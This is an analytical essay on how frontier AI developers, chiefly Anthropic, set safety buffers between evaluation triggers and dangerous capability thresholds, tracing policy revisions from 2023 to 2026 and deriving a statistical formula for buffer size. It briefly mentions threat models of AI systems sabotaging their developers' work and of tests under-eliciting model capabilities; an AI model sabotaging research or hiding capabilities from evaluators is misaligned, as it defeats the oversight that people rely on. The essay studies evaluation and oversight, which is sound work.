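If effective compute grows 35x a year, a 6x buffer lasts about six months. In that time the horizon grows 1.8x under the older trend and 3.3x under the newer one. If the capability threshold is completing eight-hour software tasks, a 6x trigger corresponds to a horizon of about 4.4 hours under the older trend and 2.4 hours under the newer one. Perhaps effective compute was growing faster in 2024 and 2025, and the conversion from compute to horizon may not have changed. But a company with a 6x buffer has to know whether compute growth or the conversion changed before it can write the test.

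Broad averages have mostly moved smoothly. METR can fit a single curve to each model because success declines gradually as tasks get longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose at a roughly constant rate for long stretches, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now also covers events from late 2026. If dangerous abilities behave like these averages, a company can forecast them from earlier models, and the size of the buffer matters less than the quality of the forecast.

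Individual skills have improved less predictably. Davidson and colleagues describe techniques that helped small models little and large ones a lot, such as including solved examples in the prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step also usually helped more as models grew, though they found smaller gains from it in some newer models. A test on today's model can therefore understate how much the same technique will add to the next one. Davidson and colleagues gave no compute-equivalent gain for several programs that turn a model into an agent, because the model couldn't do the task without them and there was no baseline for comparison.

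Steady improvement on individual steps can also produce a sudden rise in completed tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it does so 54% of the time. A tester who scores only the finished task would therefore see the model go from mostly failing to succeeding more than half the time, even though each step improved only modestly. Many of the abilities that worry companies have this form, because building a working weapon requires getting every step right. A buffer in effective compute gives more protection if its trigger is based on individual steps, but the frameworks that stated a multiple did not require this.

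The same problem affects how a jump looks from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden step at Mythos, a 2026 model, and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that the points look like a faster trend when the company's unreleased models are included.

### The acceleration of 2025 and 2026

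The best recent evidence on the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

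The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

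If these speed-ups carried over directly to effective compute, the 42 days of slack would shrink to 30 at a speed-up of 1.4, 22 at 1.9 and 14 at 2.9. Only the lowest estimates would still leave a month for testing.

They may not carry over, because METR measured growth in AECI, a score built from benchmark results, rather than in effective compute. It compared how fast the score rose in two periods. Gaining points twice as fast means that effective compute is growing twice as fast only if each point requires the same multiple of effective compute. Some of the benchmarks are close to saturation, which distorts the scale. The baselines also differ. Anthropic's 35x describes the world's leading models up to early 2024, while METR's comparison begins in March 2024 and covers one company. If Anthropic was already progressing faster than the earlier trend by then, the slack is shorter than these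 figures suggest.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, connects the two quantities with a simple model. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. She treats overall capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term for better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. So if overall progress became twice as fast, progress in methods must have sped up by more than that, and Cotra estimates it became 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic's 2024 figures give a similar answer. If training compute still grew 4.2x a year, the yearly gain from better methods would have to rise from 8.4x to about 300x, which is 2.7 times the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale.

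This is a point in favor of effective compute as a unit, whatever its other faults, because a buffer set in raw training compute would not have reflected the acceleration at all.

It is less clear what the acceleration means for dangerous abilities. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters infer from the Epoch index with those OpenAI and Google have reported for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, benchmark gains greatly overstate practical ability, and a buffer that looks too small on a benchmark may be large enough in practice. That would be more reassuring for weapons that need months of laboratory work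 than for hacking, where the attacker can quickly check whether an exploit works.

Whether a company could fix its buffer by measuring the new rate once depends on what caused the speed-up. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, better models speed up the work on their successors, and the slack measured in days could keep shrinking. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. nostalgebraist suspects a one-time change. The slope of the Epoch index roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and for Anthropic's in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same boost later. The new rate could then hold steady for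 a while, but a company that had sized its buffer from the previous eighteen months of data would still have had its slack cut in half with little warning.

When growth is faster, the 4x rule requires tests sooner, but the tests don't automatically get shorter. They might if evaluators benefit from the same tools as everyone else. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put the boost from internal models at about 12x. If a quarter of that reached the people writing and running the tests, they could get more done in 21 days in 2026 than in 42 days in 2023. But trials with human volunteers would still take about as long, and so would getting executives to agree on what the results mean.

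That last step can be slow. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A buffer is meant to put that threshold at a point where the risk is still low, so this is not an example of overshoot. But METR published its view 113 days after 15 July. At 35x a year, effective compute grows 3x in that time, and at double that pace it grows 9x.

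## What Anthropic disclosed about its deadline and buffer, and how it revised them

Anthropic kept its first policy in force for thirteen months. When it published the replacement in October 2024, it also published a short review of how well it had followed the old one. The review listed four ways it had fallen short, one of which directly concerns the 6x buffer.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

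Anthropic finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Its teams used the extra time to improve their elicitation, which Anthropic thought made the evaluations better. The delay hardly matters for safety, because at a growth rate of 35x a year, effective compute increases by only about 3% in three days.

Anthropic had also changed the tasks it used to test autonomous abilities without updating its 2023 policy, which had named some tasks as placeholders. Anthropic believed the new tests better measured the ability to do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It said the policy was ambiguous about whether such a change needed a formal update.

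Missing elicitation techniques matter more for the buffer. Some evaluations did not use chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step) or best-of-N (letting it try a task several times and keeping the best attempt), though both were standard by 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) suggests that they might have produced "slightly better" performance, and the review rates the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. That may be right for those tests. But most of the techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues improved performance on at least one benchmark by as much as a more than 5x increase in compute would. On a test where a technique helps that much, omitting it could use up most of a 6x buffer.

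Anthropic also disclosed that in one domain, which it did not name, the evaluations "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It explained that its current techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal for now because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" in the future.

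This settles one of the five complaints, because Anthropic acknowledged that it had no data tying the 6x buffer to a rate of failure. The admission probably applies to the other domains too, since Anthropic attributed the problem to the techniques, and its testers presumably had the same techniques there. Evaluations that Anthropic designed to leave a 6x buffer may therefore have left 3x or 15x.

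The judgment that the risk was minimal is still plausible. If the best guess is that a model is between 20x and 200x short of a dangerous ability, a company can conclude without a precise figure that it is more than 6x short. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the tests still showed its models to be far enough from the thresholds. Rough predictions fail when a model gets closer, because an estimate of, say, 2x to 20x can't show whether the model is more than 6x short, and that is when a company would need the buffer. Anthropic's reassurance therefore covered the models of 2024 but would not hold indefinitely, as Anthropic more or less acknowledged.

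Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed to make its policies more flexible and keep better track of whether it was following them.

### What replaced the 6x figure

Version 2.0 kept the 4x step and made it part of a preliminary assessment, which takes less work than a full one. Anthropic checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if it is at least 4x ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months of better fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. Any model that qualifies gets a comprehensive assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, can also order one at any time.

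Anthropic's reason for doubling the three-month limit was that frequent deadlines had crowded out better testing. The first year supports this, since one round overran and others skipped standard techniques. But the same reason would support any longer interval, and Anthropic did not explain why it chose six months over four or five. Calendar time was also only a substitute for a metric Anthropic lacked, and it becomes a less accurate one when progress speeds up. Six months of new techniques yield a gain of about 1.7x at the usual pace and 3x at double that pace, but the rule calls for a test only after six months in both cases.

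Anthropic replaced the 6x buffer with a requirement to make a case that the model was "sufficiently" far below each capability threshold. It had to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that testers with an attacker's resources couldn't draw those skills out. It also had to informally forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise the test results before the next round of testing.

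Applied strictly, the forecasts would again imply a numerical buffer. Between two comprehensive assessments, a model can gain nearly 4x from training and another 1.7x from six months of new techniques. To be sure of staying below the threshold until the next assessment, a model has to start about 7x below it. In the running example, with the dangerous ability at 600 units, only models below about 87 units would pass. This buffer, calculated entirely from Anthropic's own figures, is slightly larger than the one Anthropic had just dropped.

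Anthropic did not apply the forecasts this strictly, though. Its staff had to make them, but no particular forecast would cause a model to fail. Anthropic said in a footnote that it hoped to improve the forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which suggests that it did not yet rely on them. Under another footnote, if a model turns out to be "just barely below the threshold", the Responsible Scaling Officer *may* limit further training to less than the usual 4x until the stronger safeguards are ready. So Anthropic could find the same model both sufficiently far below the threshold and just barely below it. A model at 550 units could pass, although under the 2023 rules the alarm should have gone off at 100. Unless the officer stepped in, the 4x rule would not require another full test until 2,200.

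The 2024 version was stricter in one respect, because it required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. At least on paper, a crude test therefore brings the safeguards forward, since it makes that harder to show. Under the 2023 rules, a crude test was convenient for the company because an ability it missed raised no concern. The new margin also grows with the testers' uncertainty, unlike a fixed 6x. How well this works depends on who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and the policy gave that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

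For AI research, Anthropic also introduced something like a buffer measured in ability instead of compute. The capability threshold was full automation of an entry-level researcher's job, or a dramatic acceleration of progress. To rule it out, Anthropic only had to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. How much warning this gives depends on how long a researcher's tasks are. If the job requires projects that take a month of working time, models must go from eight-hour tasks to month-long ones, a bit over four doublings. At the two doubling times for METR's time horizons, that would take about 15 or 31 months, much longer than the six months that a 6x buffer lasts at the trend rate. The month-long project is only an illustrative assumption, but outsiders could argue about it and check it against data on real jobs.

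### The exchange over "routinely"

Anthropic staff replied to Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The thread shows how much a deadline's strength depends on small details of wording. The main reply came from a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team who had worked on the update.

Anthropic had promised to carry out preliminary assessments "routinely", and to follow up with a comprehensive one if six months had passed. Stein-Perlman objected to the word "routinely" and thought Anthropic should promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The Anthropic employee saw no difference between the two promises. Stein-Perlman replied that if "routinely" means every two months, Anthropic might run a preliminary assessment after five and a half months, find that a comprehensive one isn't due yet, and not check again until seven and a half months.

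At the trend rate, effective compute including new techniques grows about 9x in seven and a half months, more than the whole of the old buffer. This wouldn't necessarily trigger the 4x rule, because growth from training alone would be only about 3x at the first check. Nobody in the thread thought Anthropic meant to test so rarely. Stein-Perlman said he was mostly annoyed about legibility, because he compares companies' commitments and wanted to be able to say what Anthropic had clearly committed to. He invited the employee to state the six-month promise explicitly.

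Another commenter read the first policy as requiring each round of tests to *finish* within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take, and guessed that this had caused the three-day overrun. On this reading, the update was meant to require only that a round *start* in time. The commenter found the change very reasonable but noted that Anthropic then couldn't quite say that it did a comprehensive assessment every six months. If testing takes another month, the results can arrive seven months after the previous assessment began to go out of date.

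Stein-Perlman also disputed the claim that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Anthropic had written in its report on Claude 3 that it expected to have "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". The employee then restated the claim more precisely in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. Stein-Perlman had already accepted that conclusion in his post. One purpose of a buffer is to absorb testing errors, and the employee was relying on the distance to the threshold to do this, although Anthropic had just said that it could not confidently predict that distance. For models as weak as those of 2024, the rough estimate was probably good enough.

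The sharpest dispute was over the autonomy test, and here Stein-Perlman turned out to be wrong. He had read the 2023 policy as setting the capability threshold at 50% success on a specific list of tasks. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 called the same 50% a "yellow line", the company's internal term for an evaluation trigger; the "red line" was the threshold itself. Anthropic seemed to him to have turned its threshold into a mere warning and then called the matter an ambiguity. He wrote that he would have called this a lie if the staff he had spoken to hadn't seemed to genuinely misunderstand it.

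Another commenter reread the text and found that the threshold covered a class of tasks and that the listed tasks were only examples. Anthropic had therefore not clearly changed its policy, though the commenter still thought the trigger was poor. Stein-Perlman replied "Mea culpa", moved the criticism to a footnote marked as wrong, and said he believed he had corrected it everywhere he had made it in public.

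According to the retraction, Anthropic did not move its threshold. The mistake shows how hard the buffer was to see, since one of the most careful outside readers of these policies had confused the trigger with the threshold.

### From precautionary safeguards to version 3.4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the rule that it must act when it cannot rule out a threshold, and released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had passed the threshold for helping people build chemical or biological weapons, but, unlike with its earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. Anthropic had foreseen this situation in a footnote to version 2.0, which describes a possibly long period in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot exclude the risk.

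If Opus 4 was below the threshold, the safeguards came early, as a buffer is meant to ensure. This is the best evidence that the 2024 approach could work without a number. But Opus 4 may have been above the threshold, and Anthropic never estimated how far below it the model might be, so the size of any margin is unknown.

Anthropic had narrowed the security half of those safeguards on 14 May, eight days before the release. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, while the earlier text excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenario requires many people to have access to an unguarded model, that such access is more likely to come from people bypassing the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic still made the standard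 somewhat easier to meet just before it had to meet it.

By February 2026, Anthropic was having the same difficulty with AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those judgments alone, it had promised to publish a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, covering the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. This was close in substance to what the threshold would have required.

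Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold. Its new threshold for AI research is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A separate threshold covers AI systems with the access and ability to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic also dropped the fixed testing schedule, including the 4x step, and promised a Risk Report every three to six months instead. Each report describes the models' capabilities and the safeguards in place, and assesses the overall risk.

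| Version | Schedule | Required distance below the threshold | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests every 4x and every 3 months | 6x (an aim) | Pause training |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessment after 4x or 6 months of new techniques | "Sufficiently" far | Interim measures, and no training of equally capable models until security is in place |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | None stated | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
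| 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months, covering models up to 30 days before publication | None stated | As in version 3.0 |

Version 3.4 of the policy, which was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, contains no numeric buffer. The figures 4x and 6x now appear only in the changelog entry explaining Anthropic's 2024 changes.

The schedule now governs when Anthropic publishes Risk Reports. Each report may describe models as they stood 30 days earlier, and the next may come six months after the last. A model that Anthropic starts to use internally just after one report's coverage date could therefore wait seven months for a full report. At the trend rate, effective compute grows about 8x in that time. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the new coverage dates.

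Off-cycle updates are supposed to close this gap. When Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model. For internal models, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared public releases with the latest Risk Report. It now compares them with every public analysis, including those in system cards (the technical reports it publishes with its models), to avoid repeating an analysis.

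Thirty days is quite short, since effective compute grows only about 1.3x in that time at the trend rate. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes a determination, and Anthropic has no deadline for making one after a model appears. "Significantly" also has no numerical definition, whereas "notably more capable" in version 2.0 meant 4x. Stein-Perlman's complaint about "routinely" would apply more strongly here. An off-cycle update is a publication, so it informs people about a risk but doesn't by itself reduce it.

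### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic rewrote the AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or *expects* a doubling in the normal pace of AI progress, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. The normal pace is the pace without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, training compute and better methods each contribute 3x a year, so the normal rate is 9x a year and doubling the pace means about 81x.

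Anthropic's view changed quickly in its filings that autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the version of 26 October, it did not say that it was close to the threshold. On 2 November, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026), the company added that it might meet the threshold imminently, and that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it occurred. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what Anthropic had observed from current models.

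In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic does not count the model as meeting the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

In principle, a trigger based on expectation can serve as a buffer, and for this threshold it may be the only thing that can, because a pace of progress has to last for months before anyone can measure it. Stein-Perlman had noted that under the 2024 version, which set the threshold at roughly 1,000x growth in a year, a company that waited until it had observed such a year would by then be growing even faster. Anthropic had allowed for either "observed or projected" growth since 2024, so the expectation clause was not new.

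A six-month forecast can also be expressed as a buffer in effective compute. If Anthropic acts on what it expects six months from now, it acts about 5.9x ahead at the trend rate, very close to the old 6x buffer. When progress speeds up, six months cover more growth, so the buffer grows too, unlike a fixed multiple.

But this only works if the company looks a known distance ahead, and version 3.4 has no forecasting horizon. Anthropic could meet the threshold because it expects a doubling next month or in two years. The warning seems to have been short. Fifteen days separated a filing that didn't mention an imminent crossing from one declaring that it had happened. If the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, as METR thought plausible, the declaration came almost four months late. METR's estimate of the acceleration is uncertain and uses a different baseline from the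 policy's, so this isn't proof that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but it makes it unlikely that the expectation clause gave as much time as 6x was supposed to.

A buffer also needs work that the company has to finish before a model reaches the threshold. In 2023 that work was the next level of safeguards, and training had to stop if they weren't ready. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold has weaker consequences. If Anthropic heavily redacts a Risk Report on a model that meets the threshold, it must obtain an outside review of the report. If it is clearly ahead of all competitors, it must delay development until it has a strong safety case, and if all its competitors have strong safety measures, it must match them. Otherwise, it plans to carry out a list of security and monitoring projects. Declaring early that a model meets the threshold gives staff and outsiders more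 time to prepare, but in most circumstances Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if the preparations fall behind.

### Correction or relaxation

Sympathetically read, this history shows that Anthropic published a number, found that it could not measure it, and said so, but it can also be read as Anthropic loosening each limit as it became inconvenient. Some of the revisions support the first reading and others support the second.

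The first reading is stronger for the 6x figure. Nothing suggests that the buffer ever delayed a training run, and Anthropic and its critic agreed that 2024 models were far from the thresholds. Outsiders could not have discovered that the tests in one domain weren't designed around 6x, so Anthropic had little to gain by revealing it. The explanation also fits the evidence that compute predicts particular abilities poorly.

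Although Anthropic could not predict a buffer confidently, it had made rough predictions and could have published them as a range, such as "probably between 5x and 50x". That would also have been an honest correction, and critics could have compared the range with later results. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these frameworks, called the new policy weaker and vaguer. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* agreed that it was vaguer but pointed out that the old policy had never been very precise either.

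The change from three months to six looks more like a mild relaxation. The three-month limit was a burden on the teams, and Anthropic doubled it after missing it once. Counting from the start of testing would have been enough to fix a three-day overrun. Wanting better tests justifies some more time, but Anthropic didn't estimate how much. Stein-Perlman himself thought six months was fine for now, but expected it to become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. He would then have preferred tests on the final model before each release, even though these delay releases and give companies a reason to rush.

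Version 3.0 relaxed the policy for a different reason. Anthropic argued that if one company pauses while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. This argument is about competition, so it would apply equally if Anthropic could measure its buffer perfectly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

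The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic with announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier commitments, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on, which will make future trust and coordination harder. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post by an Anthropic employee, recalls Anthropic employees saying in private, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound them to a mast. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

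A good general argument for flexibility is that nobody knows in advance which security measures will turn out to be best, so a company that commits to a list will waste resources. One participant in the 2024 thread was persuaded by it after first criticizing Anthropic for abandoning specific measures. The argument applies less well to a buffer, because a company can replace a wrong multiple at the next revision, provided that it says why, whereas a wrong security measure can waste years of engineering.

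Anthropic's actions after 2024 are the best guide to which reading of the number is right. It had called a precise buffer "still an aspirational goal", promised to improve its forecasts, and warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary once capabilities stopped rising so smoothly. If Anthropic had dropped 6x only because it couldn't measure it, it should have returned to the problem as measurement improved. Measurement has improved somewhat, with METR's time horizons and Anthropic's own capability index, and the pace of progress has roughly doubled. Yet version 3.4 of the policy does not require a Risk Report to forecast future test results. In that version, Anthropic does say it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for automated research. Such a threshold would be an evaluation trigger with a buffer behind it, but the current policy does not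 define one.

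## Setting a buffer from a stated probability of error

A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes present practice as setting buffers in effective compute, "or simply some n-months in human time". A company could calculate *n* from a stated error tolerance and estimates of how fast its models improve and how far off its tests tend to be.

A shop solves a similar problem when it decides how low to let its stock run before reordering. It needs enough to cover expected sales until the delivery arrives, plus a reserve in case it sells more. The size of the reserve depends on how much sales vary and how often the shop is willing to run out.

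### A formula for the buffer

The same reasoning gives a formula for the buffer. It uses natural logarithms because effective compute grows by multiplication, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

ln *B* = ln *G* + ln *P* + *z* × *σ*

- *B* is the buffer, as a multiple of effective compute.
- *G* is the growth in effective compute from training between one test and the next.
- *P* is the expected gain from post-training enhancements over the same period.
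- *σ* is the combined standard deviation of three errors, √(*m*² + *e*² + *f*²). Here *m* is measurement error (noise in the test), *e* is elicitation error (ability the testers fail to draw out), and *f* is forecast error (misjudging future gains or the point at which the dangerous ability appears). All three are in logarithms of effective compute.
- *z* is the number of standard deviations that leaves only the tolerated chance of overshoot. It is 1.64 for a tolerance of 5% and 2.33 for 1%.

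This is a textbook safety margin applied to overshoot, not a formula that Anthropic or Google published.

The formula assumes the worst case from the earlier example, in which the model was just under the trigger at the last test, it then grows by the full interval, and the company stops training as soon as the next test sets off the alarm. If training continues during the tests, *G* has to include that growth too. The formula also assumes that the three errors are independent and normally distributed, which is questionable.

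It is easy to count post-training gains twice. Anthropic's estimate of 35x growth a year already includes 3x from post-training, so six months of growth at that rate is 5.9x in total. Multiplying by another 1.73x for six months of new techniques would wrongly give 10x. If *G* comes from a measure that reflects post-training, *P* should be 1. To avoid a similar error with elicitation, *e* should include techniques that existed at the time of the test but that the testers didn't use, and *P* should include only techniques discovered afterwards.

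### A worked example

If a company evaluates its models at every 4x increase in effective compute, and six months of post-training enhancements give a 1.73x gain, it would need a buffer of 6.9x (4 × 1.73) even if it made no errors. This assumes that training takes six months to raise effective compute 4x, which is a little faster than the trend.

Suppose the company's estimates are typically off by a factor of 2, meaning that the true value is between half and double the estimate about two times in three. For a tolerance of 5%, the error term multiplies the buffer by 2 to the power of 1.64, or 3.1, so the company needs a buffer of about 22x. A tolerance of 1% requires about 35x. If the typical error is only a factor of 1.2, a tolerance of 5% requires about 9x.

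| Tolerated chance of overshoot | Typical error 1.2x | Typical error 2x | Typical error 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9x | 6.9x | 6.9x |
| 10% | 8.8x | 17x | 28x |
| 5% | 9.4x | 22x | 42x |
| 1% | 11x | 35x | 89x |

If the dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute, a 22x buffer puts the trigger at about 27 units, compared with 100 under Anthropic's 6x buffer. A 35x buffer equals a year of progress at the trend rate. If the company trains for another month while it runs the tests, the 22x buffer becomes about 29x.

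The top row of the table shows the roughly 7x buffer that follows from the growth figures in Anthropic's 2024 policy. It includes no margin for error, so in the worst case a company that used it would overshoot half the time.

All of these inputs are illustrative, and the buffer depends mostly on the error term. With a typical error of 2x, making the tolerance ten times stricter, from 10% to 1%, doubles the buffer. With a tolerance of 5%, raising the typical error from 1.2x to 3x more than quadruples it. Disagreement about how accurate the tests are can therefore change the buffer much more than disagreement about how cautious to be. Nobody has measured that accuracy well, but Anthropic's statement in 2024 that it could not predict a buffer confidently suggests a typical error well above 1.2x.

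### The chance of overshoot under Anthropic's 6x

The formula also gives the chance of overshoot for a given buffer. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, 4x from training and about 1.32x from three months of new techniques multiply to about 5.3x, so the 6x buffer leaves a margin of only 1.14x for all errors combined. In the worst case, the chance of overshoot is then about 24% if the typical error is 1.2x and about 43% if it is 2x.

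That makes the 6x figure look worse than it should, because a model is rarely just under the trigger at the last test. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in the 4x range below the trigger, measured on a log scale, the average chance of overshoot falls to about 2% with the small error and 15% with the large one.

The worst case also assumes that training raises effective compute 4x in three months, much faster than the trend. At the trend rate, training would have raised it only 1.9x by the time the three-month rule required a test. Even a model that had just missed the trigger would then overshoot only about 10% of the time with the large error, and practically never with the small one.

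So a 6x buffer looks fairly good for a company with accurate tests and models that improve at the usual pace, but poor for one whose estimates are off by a factor of 2 and whose models are improving quickly.

If Anthropic had kept the 6x buffer when it moved to a six-month schedule in 2024, overshoot would have been more likely. Expected growth in the worst case is 6.9x, so only a large enough error in the favorable direction could prevent overshoot. Better tests make such an error less likely, which raises the chance of overshoot from 58% with the large error to 79% with the small one.

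### Five tasks and the noise in a test

Measurement error is the easiest of the three to calculate, and Anthropic's five-task test for autonomous abilities shows how large it can be. A model had to pass half of the tasks, which means three, to trigger the alarm. In an appendix to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen "a conservative 50% threshold" to implement the safety buffer. But the capability threshold was also 50%, so the pass mark alone couldn't separate the alarm from the capability threshold.

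If the five tasks are a random sample, a model exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of passing each one. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, 16 have two passes or fewer (one with none, five with one and ten with two), so the alarm would miss such a model half the time.

The lenient pass rule, one success in ten tries, may have supplied some of the missing margin. Anthropic allowed ten tries because it expected that a model passing a task 10% of the time could easily be improved. How much the extra tries help depends on how a model's successes are spread over the tasks. A model with a 50% chance on every try at every task will almost certainly pass each task at least once in ten tries and set off the alarm. Even a model with a 10% chance per try would set it off about 77% of the time, which is a generous margin. But if a model always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the other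 half, the extra tries add nothing, and the alarm again has an even chance of going off. Real models are probably somewhere in between.

Adding tasks doesn't help if the pass mark stays at half. A model that passes exactly half of all tasks has about an even chance of falling short whether the test has five tasks or five hundred. To reduce that chance, the company has to lower the pass mark, and having more tasks lets it do so without setting off the alarm for much weaker models. The table shows the tradeoff.

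| Tasks | Passes that set off the alarm | Chance of missing a model that passes 50% of all such tasks | Chance of an alarm for a model that passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 3% | 83% |
| 20 | 6 | 2% | 58% |
| 50 | 19 | 3% | 14% |
| 100 | 42 | 4% | Under 1% |

With five tasks, a company can get the chance of a miss below 5% only if it treats a single pass as an alarm, and it would then pause for quite weak models. Keeping both misses and false alarms reasonably rare takes about 50 tasks. Anthropic allowed roughly $1,000 of computing per attempt, so ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost at most about $500,000 per round, which a frontier company can afford. Writing 50 good tasks and reading the transcripts, as Anthropic planned to do, is probably the harder part.

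A company has to convert this noise into effective compute before using it in the buffer formula. Suppose a model's pass rate rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from 30% to 70% over a tenfold increase. With five tasks, the standard error at a 50% pass rate is 22 percentage points, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.6 in effective compute. For a tolerance of 5%, that noise alone would raise the buffer in the worked example from 6.9x to about 58x. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points, which corresponds to a factor of 1.3, and the buffer is about 11x.

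### What existing methods can supply

Statisticians have standard tools for estimating the measurement term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set and reporting a standard error with every score. For pass/fail tasks, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share passed and *n* is the number of tasks. Miller works at Anthropic, which had dropped the 6x figure three weeks before the paper came out.

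Miller's results on repeated sampling matter for tests like the one with five tasks. Giving the model several tries at each question and averaging the results reduces only the noise from variation in its answers to the same question. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, this can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which questions happened to be on the test.

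Related questions also give less information than the same number of independent ones. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. If the same were true of a dangerous-capability test, 100 tasks would give about as much information as 11 independent ones.

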